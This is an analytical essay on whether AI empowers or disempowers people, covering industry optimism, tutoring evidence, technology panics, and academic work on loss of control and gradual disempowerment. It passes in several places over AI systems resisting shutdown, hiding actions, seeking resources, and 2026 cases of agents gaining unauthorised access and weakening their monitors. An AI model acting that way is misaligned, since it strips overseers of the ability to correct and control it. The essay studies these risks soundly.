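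Berlin's warning about positive liberty supports the optimists in a different way. He feared that rulers could abuse the idea by claiming to know what a person's "real" self wants and then coercing him in its name. Anyone who wants to keep adults away from chatbots for the sake of their authentic values should take his warning seriously. It also applies to an AI assistant that steers its user towards goals it has inferred for her.

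### Andreessen, Zuckerberg and Altman

The investor Marc Andreessen gives the most sweeping version of this reply in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He lists charges people make against technology, including that it "impairs our humanity", and calls them lies. He also says that slowing AI down would lead to deaths and amount to a form of murder. This position leaves almost no room for trade-offs, so a single well-documented harm to autonomy is a problem for him in a way it isn't for someone who argues only that AI does more good than harm.

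Mark Zuckerberg's version of this reply, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), is about who holds power as much as what people can do. He expects superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities, within a few years, and thinks the danger is that a few people or institutions will control it. He says that someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when she was wrong, but that courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. He also promises everyone a patient tutor of the kind only some parents can now pay for. He cites no studies to support his predictions of these gains.

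The lawyer example skips the case that seems most likely, in which everyone has some access but some people have much more, as PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out. Meta plans free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computation. According to OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), a typical "power user" of ChatGPT already uses seven times as much computation as a typical user. A landlord who could buy far more legal reasoning than his tenant would keep an advantage, though it might be smaller than the one he has now, when he has a lawyer and she has none.

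People can also have access to AI without having power over it. A critic quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026) supports open-source AI but says that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even open ones.

Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, is more guarded. In *Our principles*, he says that AI will give people "more capability and agency", but that AI companies shouldn't make the key decisions alone and that OpenAI may at times have to trade some empowerment for more resilience. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that he and his chief scientist have also written that automating everything is not the future they want. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described great benefits from AI in medicine and economic development, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature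 enough for the power that AI will bring (Amodei, 2026).

The industry no longer agrees on whether people should stay in charge. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 2026) reported a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for AI.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a more cautious case that people can keep control. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human direction. They intend this as a description of present AI, a prediction, and a recommendation about how to treat it.

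Their reasoning starts from how technologies spread. Researchers make models more capable, companies turn those capabilities into products, a few people adopt the products, and then organisations slowly change how they work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, gives factories as an example of the last stage. Owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that they could send electricity wherever they needed it, and to rebuild factories around the assembly line. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this slow process gives people many chances to shape the result, because harms and benefits come when somebody puts AI to use. A hospital, a union or a regulator can intervene at that point without controlling what happens in the laboratory.

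Narayanan expects many workers to become something like crane operators, who decide what to lift and where to put it while the machine does the lifting. He doesn't think this will happen by itself. He also says it would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government if AI systems came to own and run companies, however well aligned the systems were.

He also worries about falling into a "dependence spiral", in which he uses AI for a task he hasn't mastered and loses what little skill he had. To avoid this, he tries to learn the task first, and he spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working. If he isn't exhausted at the end of the day, he suspects that he has handed over too much to AI. This is a demanding standard. A professor can organise his week this way more easily than a nurse coming off a night shift can, and an account of how people will keep control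 has to apply to both.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. She thinks it may change what it means to be human more than any of them did. Her objection has some force, because the rich-society case, in which AI does all the work and people decide little, could also arrive over several decades. People would then have time to act, but they could also get used to the change as it happened.

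Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI models have since beaten professional canvassers at changing political attitudes, which makes the forecast seem less likely to hold. That isn't quite the same test, though, since adopting a new opinion need not be against anyone's interests.

Much then depends on ordinary institutions doing their jobs. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), largely accepts the argument about slow economic change, but thinks that AI's dangers emerge too unpredictably for normal rules and that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that keeping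 a dangerous capability from the public gains a few months at most before others match it, and that governments should focus on resilience, such as better security for hospitals and power grids. They admit that the American government is bad at this work, which is a serious admission because their hopes for human control depend on it.

### Two tutoring trials and a man who lost his voice

The second premise is partly an empirical claim, and there is good evidence for it in some settings. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard students learn one physics topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class, swapping the topics for half of the students. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in a median of 49 minutes compared with 60 minutes in class. But the instructors had written the tutor's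 solutions in advance and told it to give one step at a time, and the students took the tests straight afterwards. The study also tested Harvard students rather than people who lack good teaching.

*Tutor CoPilot* (2024), by Rose Wang and colleagues, comes closer to supporting the optimists' claim. The study covered 900 human tutors and 1,800 pupils from communities that schools had long served badly. The researchers gave some of the tutors, chosen at random, an AI tool that suggested what an experienced teacher might say next. Among pupils whose tutors had the tool, 66% mastered the topic of a lesson, compared with 62% of the other pupils. The gain was nine percentage points for pupils of low-rated tutors, and the tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. It brought weaker tutors closer to good ones, but a human tutor still taught the pupils.

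Some of the clearest gains in independence are among disabled people. Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 on a 45-year-old man with motor neurone disease whose speech had become almost impossible to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in his brain. A neural network translated the signals he produced when he tried to speak, a language model helped to pick the most likely words, and a computer read them out in an imitation of his former voice. The system got 97.5% of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000, at about 32 words a minute, and he used it in conversation for more than 248 hours. He is one patient and needed brain surgery, so his case is weak evidence of how many people AI will help, but he seems to have gained autonomy on any plausible theory of it.

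All of these systems were built for a specific purpose by people who knew what a good result would look like. Ordinary chatbots that give pupils the answers have done worse, so the evidence supports the second premise for well-designed tools, not for AI in general.

### When everyone else uses it

Some use of AI isn't voluntary, which weakens the argument, often made by optimists, that widespread use proves people want it. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that year that he had dismissed engineers who, without good reason, had not started using AI coding tools by his deadline. Employers have always chosen their workers' tools, and few people feel oppressed by having to use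 email, but required use doesn't show what workers would have chosen.

People can also feel pressed when nobody gives an order. Suppose 100 equally good candidates apply for 50 identical jobs, and getting one is worth 100 points. Using AI to write the application costs a candidate 10 points in money, time and annoyance. If everyone does the same thing, each has a 50% chance. A candidate who alone uses AI has a 70% chance, and one who alone refuses has a 30% chance. Her expected points are:

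| | Nobody else uses AI | Everybody else uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| She uses AI | 60 | 40 |
| She doesn't | 50 | 30 |

Each of the 100 people gains 10 points by using AI, whatever the others do. So they all use it, and each ends up with 40 points instead of 50. Nobody forced them, but they would all prefer that none of them had used it. A rule against AI applications would remove an option and leave them all better off.

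The example assumes that AI improves nothing except a candidate's place in the queue. If it also matched people to jobs that suited them, so that each job was worth more than 120 points, they would all be better off overall. Which of these is closer to the truth will depend on the use. For written job applications, the evidence suggests that AI makes matching worse. The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), studied a website for freelance work where a carefully tailored letter used to be a sign of a good worker. When they simulated AI making the letters uninformative, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

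The AI lawyers Zuckerberg describes could end up in a similar race. Narayanan and Kapoor think competition in law and scientific research is so strong that gains from AI tend to escalate an arms race and do little for society. Narayanan notes that AI has made it much easier to file lawsuits, which means more work for lawyers. The tenant with a free AI lawyer may therefore face a landlord who can afford to sue over things he would once have ignored.

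### More options and the authorship of a life

The first premise also has a problem. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as partly the author of her own life. He thought this required suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. AI can add options, but "adequate" is a threshold, and once a person has passed it, more options may not make her any more autonomous. This suggests that AI adds most to the autonomy of people who had few options, such as the man who couldn't speak, and much less to that of someone with a comfortable life who now has more recipes to choose from.

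Zuckerberg says his AI agent plans what he and his daughter will bake each weekend, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions as they go. He still seems to be choosing how to spend the afternoon, since baking was his daughter's hobby before the agent was involved. But he also wants agents to work around the clock on their users' relationships, health, careers and finances, and someone who accepted most of their suggestions would have a busy life that she had done little to plan.

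An optimist can answer that rich people have always had secretaries, accountants and coaches, that nobody thinks this makes them less independent, and that delegating small things leaves more time for large ones. But an accountant works for the client, while Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, which Zuckerberg's letter doesn't mention. He does promise that Meta's agents will share the user's goals and not the company's, and that a private mode will keep even Meta from seeing what people tell the agents. The comparison is fair only if Meta keeps those promises when they cost it money.

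### Is this one more technology panic?

Optimists often add that people have feared new technologies before, for no good reason. ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from an American think tank, blames "generations of fear mongers" for alarms about things as harmless as books and bicycles. Lonsdale made a similar point when he compared AI to the railways in Dallas.

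The psychologist Amy Orben describes such alarms in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for maladjustment in children. His work helped to bring in restrictions, but youth violence continued.

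Orben finds the same four stages each time. The public starts to worry about a new technology. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists to resolve it. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no theory to carry over from the last technology. A newer technology arrives before they have useful answers, and everyone moves on to that.

This should make people more cautious about early studies of chatbots. Orben complains that research on a new technology usually begins by treating it as one thing that affects everyone in the same way. Many critics talk about AI this way, and so do people who promise that it will empower everybody.

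But the cycle doesn't show that the fears were false, and citing Orben to dismiss concern about AI nearly reverses her argument. She argues that evidence didn't settle the fears, and that people stopped worrying about radio once they had television to worry about. She warns that someone will eventually invent a technology that does real harm, and that by the time the harm is obvious, society may depend on it too heavily to change course easily. According to the University of Cambridge, she and a colleague argue in a later report in *Science* that research on digital harms, including those of AI, moves too slowly for governments to hold companies to account.

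The usual list of panics is also selective, because people call an alarm a panic only after they have decided it was wrong. The list therefore leaves out warnings that proved right. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and other scientists warned that lead in petrol would poison the public. They were right, and the United States did not finish banning lead in road fuel until 1996.

Most of Orben's cases concern what children did in their spare time, and the adults who raised the alarm generally thought they were immune, but Narayanan is worried about losing his own skills. Several heads of AI companies also warn that AI might be dangerous, which comic-book publishers didn't do about comics. Such warnings may partly be meant to advertise how powerful the product is, but they make it harder to attribute the whole alarm to people who don't understand AI. And the residents of Beaver Dam, whose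 officials hid a data centre from them, would have a complaint even if every fear about chatbots were groundless.

Orben doubts that governments will ever have all the evidence they want in time. Following the technology scholar David Collingridge, she suggests that governments decide early, keep checking the results, and prefer technologies that are easy to correct. By that standard, a school that tries out an AI tutor for a year takes a fairly small risk, while a town that approves a data centre takes a larger one because it can't easily reverse its decision once the developer has built the centre.

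## Gradual disempowerment and loss of control: the academic arguments

Some researchers fear that AI could leave a whole society without the remedies available to a town that regrets its data centre, which can sue, buy out the owner or elect a new council. This could happen through a loss of control, in which AI systems escape the people who run them. It could also happen through gradual disempowerment, in which every AI system follows its instructions but companies, audiences and governments slowly stop needing people and then stop responding to them.

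### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The loss is active if AI systems undermine oversight, for example by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. It is passive if people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer control what happens, even though no AI system has resisted them.

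The usual argument for an active loss of control starts from the fact that an AI system can't finish a task once somebody switches it off. A capable system that plans many steps ahead may therefore act to stay on, or to obtain money and computing power, whatever its task. Humans would lose control only if the system could also evade its overseers and somebody deployed it where it had the opportunity to do so.

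Experts disagree widely on how likely a loss of control is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to self-replicate. The authors judged a loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence points that way but has serious flaws. In particular, no study gave strong grounds for thinking its results would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so he had no obvious motive to play the evidence down. But the review covers only systems from mid-2025 or earlier.

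In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which AI agents gained unauthorised access or weakened the systems that monitored them. People were able to stop these agents, so the cases show that AI systems sometimes get round controls, but not that anyone has permanently lost control of one.

A good definition should keep such cases apart from a catastrophe, and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found no agreed definition that does. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, for example, includes AI that "operates beyond the scope intended", which could describe a cooking app that gives tax advice. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees:

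- Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as it could be, such as human extinction.

They left human disempowerment out because they thought it too uncertain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively giving up control as loss of control, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) also includes slow drift and dependency. Using "loss of control" more narrowly seems more helpful because the remedies differ. A reliable off switch works well against an AI system that resists its owner, but it does little for a country whose hospitals and power stations would fail if the AI were switched off. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, makes a similar distinction between AI systems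 that seize power and a world that AI has made too complex for people to understand or shape.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, as long as the result wasn't a foregone conclusion. The paper argues that power over things is not enough, since a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it.

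### Six claims about a slow loss

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues gave the fullest account of such a loss in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They discuss the economy, culture and the state, and call such a system "aligned" if it broadly does what people want. Their argument has six claims:

1. These systems are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
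2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
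5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If they all drift, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. When customers stop buying a company's beer, they influence the company explicitly. But the company also needs brewers, drivers and accountants, and any of them might report a fraud or refuse to dump waste in a river. It has to pay them enough to live on, and they also vote. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this implicit influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

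The argument applies even if every AI system obeys. A company's AI could do exactly what the company wants, and a ministry's AI what the ministry wants, while both institutions lose their reasons to care what people want. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, discussed this in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a version of the paper for a machine-learning conference, acknowledges that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

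### The economy

Workers receive roughly 60% of the income in a modern economy, and consumer spending makes up close to 70% of American GDP. These figures divide the same total in two ways, by who earns it and by who spends it, so they shouldn't be added together. Because ordinary people have most of the money, companies mostly make things that ordinary people want.

Once AI can do a job more cheaply than a person, a company that keeps its staff risks losing to competitors that use AI instead. Earlier machines pushed workers into other jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI could do most of the new jobs too. People may also stop investing in human skills before AI can match them. A student who expects AI to read X-rays in ten years has little reason to spend ten years learning to do it.

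AI could displace people suddenly, even if it improves steadily. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how companies combine people and machines, describes two cases. If mixed teams work best, companies gradually reduce their human share. If the best companies are either all human or all machine, the all-human companies can survive for years and then disappear together when machine production becomes cheaper. In the second case, employment figures would give very little warning.

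### Culture

Until now, people have had to create, choose and pass on every song, joke and belief, which has limited how bad a culture could be for its own members. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will remove this limit by producing and spreading ideas that can survive without healthy human believers. Much of this culture might pass between AI systems before any person saw it.

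Tom Davidson, who studies AI and concentrated power at the research group Forethought, doubts this. His *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people who keep their wealth will probably keep their cultural influence, since they can pay for culture that suits them. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what people want to buy. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts, run from much poorer countries, that influence the political opinions of very rich Americans. Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that make culture, whereas those Americans don't own the accounts. Ownership helps only if the owners want their customers to flourish, and clickbait websites already show that many owners don't.

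Sharma and colleagues connect gradual disempowerment to everyday chatbot use. They suggest that if people working with AI outcompete people working alone, but produce work that doesn't reflect their own values, important work could drift from human values too.

### The state

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, which had assembled thousands of police and troops. Their commanders held them back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. A government with automated police would not depend on human officers being willing to shoot.

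Officials may also hand power to AI to save time and money. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will come to treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide claims in seconds, while a human appeal takes three weeks. A manager under pressure to save money will consider cutting the staff who hear appeals. After enough of these cuts, claimants might still have the right to appeal but no person to hear their case.

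### A state that lives on AI taxes

The table below gives an example of how people could lose leverage while everyone gets richer. Only the 60 for wages and the 70 for consumer spending come from the American figures. The tax rates and everything in the second column are invented.

| | Today | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Income from capital, including AI | 40 | 180 |
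| Tax on wages, at 30% | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on capital income, at 20% | 8 | 36 |
| Wages as a share of these taxes | 69% | 14% |
| Consumer spending | 70 | 80 |
| Consumer spending as a share of output | 70% | 40% |

The government's revenue rises from 26 to 42, so it can afford to treat its citizens better, but it has less need to. If every worker went on strike today, production would stop and the government would lose over two-thirds of this revenue. After automation, a strike would cost it 14%, and most production would continue. Nobody has lost a vote or a legal right, and the constitution may be unchanged.

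Kulveit and colleagues compare this government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil money instead of on its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI now, before governments lose their incentive to look after people. The paper says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments provide generous services but allow little political opposition, which fits the theory better than poverty would. If the proposed tax succeeded, it would also make the government more like a rentier state.

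Evidence from oil states is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and in 2011 found no sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and still is. But oil states still need people for nearly everything except producing oil, so they are a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

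The example also assumes that governments can tax AI effectively. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) suggests that in Britain the ordinary corporate tax would reach almost none of the lasting profit, because companies would pay it to the owners of AI models as licence fees and deduct these from their taxable income. A levy on AI revenue would work better. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario automation raises output by 12%, yet automating more of the public sector puts public finances under greater strain in all but two member states. A government in this position would still need its citizens' taxes but would have fewer wages to tax. AI companies might therefore have great power over it long before it could ignore its voters.

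### How one loss leads to another

One part of society has often corrected another. When nineteenth-century factories employed small children, newspapers and churches protested and parliaments passed laws. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken all these checks at once. Companies that earn more from AI have more money to lobby for laws that favour automation, and those laws then reduce wages further. AI-made media might also persuade people that handing decisions to AI is sensible and modern.

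The obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI and support everyone who has lost a job, but people would then depend heavily on the state instead of on employers, just as they are losing influence over the state.

Davidson has asked why the three systems couldn't instead help keep each other aligned. They start out fairly well aligned, so voters could protect incomes, and people with incomes could support good journalism and honest politicians. The paper doesn't really rule this out. Its case for decline rests on competition, since a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. Ellul made the same point about those who refuse an efficient technique. The argument is weaker where governments can agree on rules that also bind their rivals.

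### The comfortable version and the worse one

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, even better than now, but their share of influence shrinks. This happens to the consumers in the table, who spend 80 instead of 70 while their share of all spending falls from 70% to 40%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until consumers' 80 bought only half as much, most consumers would be poorer than today. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such a society to "cattle in an industrial farm".

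The rich-society case, in which AI does all the work and people are comfortable but decide little, is relative disempowerment. It is also a loss of control as Chin and colleagues define it, because people get food and comfort whether or not they set themselves any goals.

A rich society in which an AI-run economy keeps people comfortable was the hardest case for a techno-pessimist, who seemed to need the premise that making one's own decisions is part of a good life. Kulveit and colleagues give a different reason for alarm, which applies even if comfort is all that matters. Nothing ensures that the economy will keep providing that comfort. If it began to use farmland for something more profitable, people could not strike and might not know whom to complain to. How worried to be depends on how likely the economy is to drift away from meeting people's needs. The paper describes mechanisms for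 this drift but gives no probability.

### When is the loss permanent?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh reaches a related conclusion through a different argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), which contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. As Jedlička summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, which she calls a "perfect storm", combines manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. None of these would destroy a society alone, but together they could leave it too weak to survive a shock.

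For example, a cyberattack that cuts off electricity for a week is much more dangerous in a country where people no longer believe official instructions and the government is already short of money. Kasirzadeh's society ends in collapse, whereas the one Kulveit and colleagues describe may run smoothly without serving people. The remedies overlap only partly, since backup power stations would help in her scenario but not help people who are no longer needed in the economy.

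In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set a stricter standard for calling the loss permanent. People must have lost both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic way to regain it. Handing any number of decisions to AI is not enough by itself. People can keep their influence without supervising every action, as long as they can still challenge decisions and change the arrangements.

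The two authors divide the process into four steps: people transfer important authority to AI, their influence erodes, the means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence. They also distinguish how much influence people have at a given moment from the chance of losing it permanently, since a country's people could have very little influence and still regain it.

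By this standard the rich society is a borderline case. Few people there know enough to overrule the systems that run it, but AI could presumably teach them. The loss would be permanent if the systems didn't accept new instructions, or if society had become so dependent on them that any serious change would cause mass starvation.

The definition helps prevent exaggeration, because a great deal of automation doesn't meet it. It is much less useful for warning people that they are losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that a failure to recover by some date wouldn't prove that recovery was impossible, so people could be well past the point of no return without being able to tell.

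### Ownership, votes and law

Davidson's main objection is that people will own the AI. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, competition may push these down to the cost of running the computers, because companies can quickly make more copies of an AI system. Governments could also tax whatever was left at more than 50%. People could use AI to invest their money, so they wouldn't need to understand the new economy to profit from it. Davidson expects economic power to become much more concentrated but to remain with people.

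Kulveit has replied that property rights depend on the state that enforces them. As Davidson pointed out, this is already true, but losing property would become more dangerous. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry, and Kulveit worries that everyone would be in the pensioner's position. He also argued that formal ownership can outlast real power. Britain's tax office, for example, is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how the revenue is used.

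The royal example partly weakens his argument. English kings noticed they were losing power and resisted. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed, and Parliament drove out James II. If owners of AI resist as hard as those kings did, the process will be disruptive and easy to notice.

Alaska is a more modern test. Since 1982 the state has paid each resident a yearly dividend, with no work required, from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Two years later voters elected a governor who promised full payments, but the legislature has kept them below what the old formula would give. Politicians still had to compete for votes over the dividend, but the law did not protect it when the state wanted the money.

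Pensioners are better evidence for the optimists. In most rich democracies they neither work nor fight, yet they receive a large part of public spending, and politicians fear them. Explicit influence through votes seems to be enough to protect their interests. A defender of the paper can answer that pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves, and that nobody knows how a state would treat a population made up only of pensioners. That is a fair answer, but it also means the second claim, about implicit influence, has never been properly tested.

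The dispute is partly about who counts as "humanity". If a few thousand owners keep control of AI, Davidson is right that humanity hasn't been disempowered. But someone who owns no shares and whose labour nobody wants would notice little difference between that outcome and human disempowerment. Davidson's prediction is nearly as bad for collective self-government as the one he rejects.

### An AI representative for everyone

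Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI representatives that would understand each person's interests, explain what was going on and bargain for her. But Kulveit doesn't think they would be enough, because companies and governments would have them too. At present a company relies on human thinking, so one clever person can sometimes outwit it. If both sides relied on AI, the side that could pay for more computation would have the advantage. A company's AI systems could also share one plan, while millions of personal representatives would each have a different client.

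A government could give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative and let the representatives debate in a kind of vast parliament. This would deal with the inequality between citizens, but only if the government also restrained the AI systems of companies and its own ministries. Kulveit concludes that people would still need a state that wanted to keep them powerful.

Alignment with one person can also hurt others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this in small, simple simulated worlds, where an AI assistant helped one user while another person shared the space. The assistant reduced the bystander's ability to act in between 27% and 96% of the worlds. The highest rate came from an assistant that worked out its user's goal and pursued it, and the lowest from one that tried to keep its user's options open. Because the worlds were artificial, the percentages don't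 measure the risk to real bystanders, but the harm occurred without any assistant disobeying anyone.

A government must also decide whom its AI should obey. Kulveit thinks ministers may end up signing whatever the AI drafts if it serves the institution. If it serves the president personally, a republic could turn into a dictatorship. Davidson asks why ministers wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. One reason might be that each minister gains from going along with it until the next election. Governments have treated other slow problems in roughly the same way.

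Optimists also point out that people could ask an honest AI whether they were losing power, and it might well tell them. But an AI trained to respect the law might refuse to help if the remedy involved breaking up a ministry or defying a court.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He says that in their scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse, and nobody forms a party, calls a successful strike or frightens a government into changing course. He accuses them of technological determinism, a charge critics also made against Ellul.

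He proposes several mechanisms that could interrupt the decline. People act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are right, just as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Those who lose jobs or freedom may organise, and unlike most earlier victims of automation, many will be highly educated professionals. People also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away a freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. Finally, countries differ, so the European Union, which protects workers more strongly, might follow a different path from the United States or China.

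Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI. This change could come before the AI itself and might prevent it from being built. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out false because it alarmed enough people.

His criticism is strongest against the idea of one smooth, worldwide process. He is less fair in suggesting that Kulveit and colleagues expect nobody to react, since they wrote the paper to provoke a reaction and propose ways to strengthen human influence. Their scenario describes what happens if present incentives continue. They could also reply that resistance has worked because those in power needed what people withheld through strikes, mutinies and tax revolts. After automation they may no longer need it, so a revolt may fail where an earlier one would have succeeded.

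This reply can be made against Jedlička's examples, the Luddites and the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830. He admits that such revolts often had short-lived effects. The labourers' revolt had longer-lasting effects, but the harvest still depended on their work.

He also concedes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. Societies have escaped earlier technological traps, but he warns against assuming that they will do so again when the technology may be cleverer than they are. He doesn't say under what conditions resistance wins, so his paper gives good reasons to expect conflict but few to expect people to end up with more power.

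### Attempts to model and measure it

If timing matters so much, people need a way to tell how far disempowerment has gone. Kulveit and colleagues called for ways to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and for research on possible tipping points. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) found that gradual disempowerment still lacked a clear formal definition, even for military AI alone.

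The most exact definition of disempowerment so far covers just one person and one AI adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines it as what the person could have achieved alone minus what she can expect to achieve at a later time, after dealing with the adviser. Both are judged by the goals she had at the outset. If she could have reached 70 alone and can now expect 60, her disempowerment is 10. If good advice has raised what she can expect to 80, it is minus 10.

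The model fixes a person's goals at the start, which makes the calculation possible, but it doesn't cover an adviser that changes what the person wants. The test that Sharma and colleagues used has the same gap. The scores also can't be added up to give a figure for a country, since one person's gain in power may be another's loss.

Other models are used to look for thresholds. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), human ability holds up well while AI capability stays below 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, then falls most steeply at about 0.85. Without the simulation's random variation, the drop comes only at 1, so 0.85 isn't a reliable figure for planning. The model also concerns skills, and a population can lose many skills without losing power. In a simulation from a LessWrong post, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, the chance to intervene ends around 2027. The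 post's author expects to be wrong in several specific ways, and the date deserves very little weight.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the economic part of the argument as a chain in which capable AI spreads, people lose paid work, and eventually they can't afford what they need. The diagram leaves out culture and most of politics, but researchers can check each link separately.

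Duvenaud has described early work on a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much influence people are losing. Until such an index exists, labour's share of income, consumers' share of spending and the share of government revenue that comes from wages can serve as partial measures, though no comparable statistic shows whether officials still read the documents they sign. A fall in all three shares would fit the theory, but an ageing population could also lower labour's share without AI.

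## Where the popular and the academic arguments agree and differ

A resident at a zoning meeting and a researcher who tracks labour's share of income may both think that ordinary people are losing their say as AI spreads, but they would probably disagree about who is gaining it. The table compares what most campaigners argue with the two academic arguments: gradual disempowerment, in which institutions slowly stop needing people, and an active loss of control, in which AI systems escape the control of the people who run them.

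| | Most campaigners | Gradual disempowerment | Active loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains power | A few companies and their owners | Perhaps nobody, or the AI systems | AI systems |
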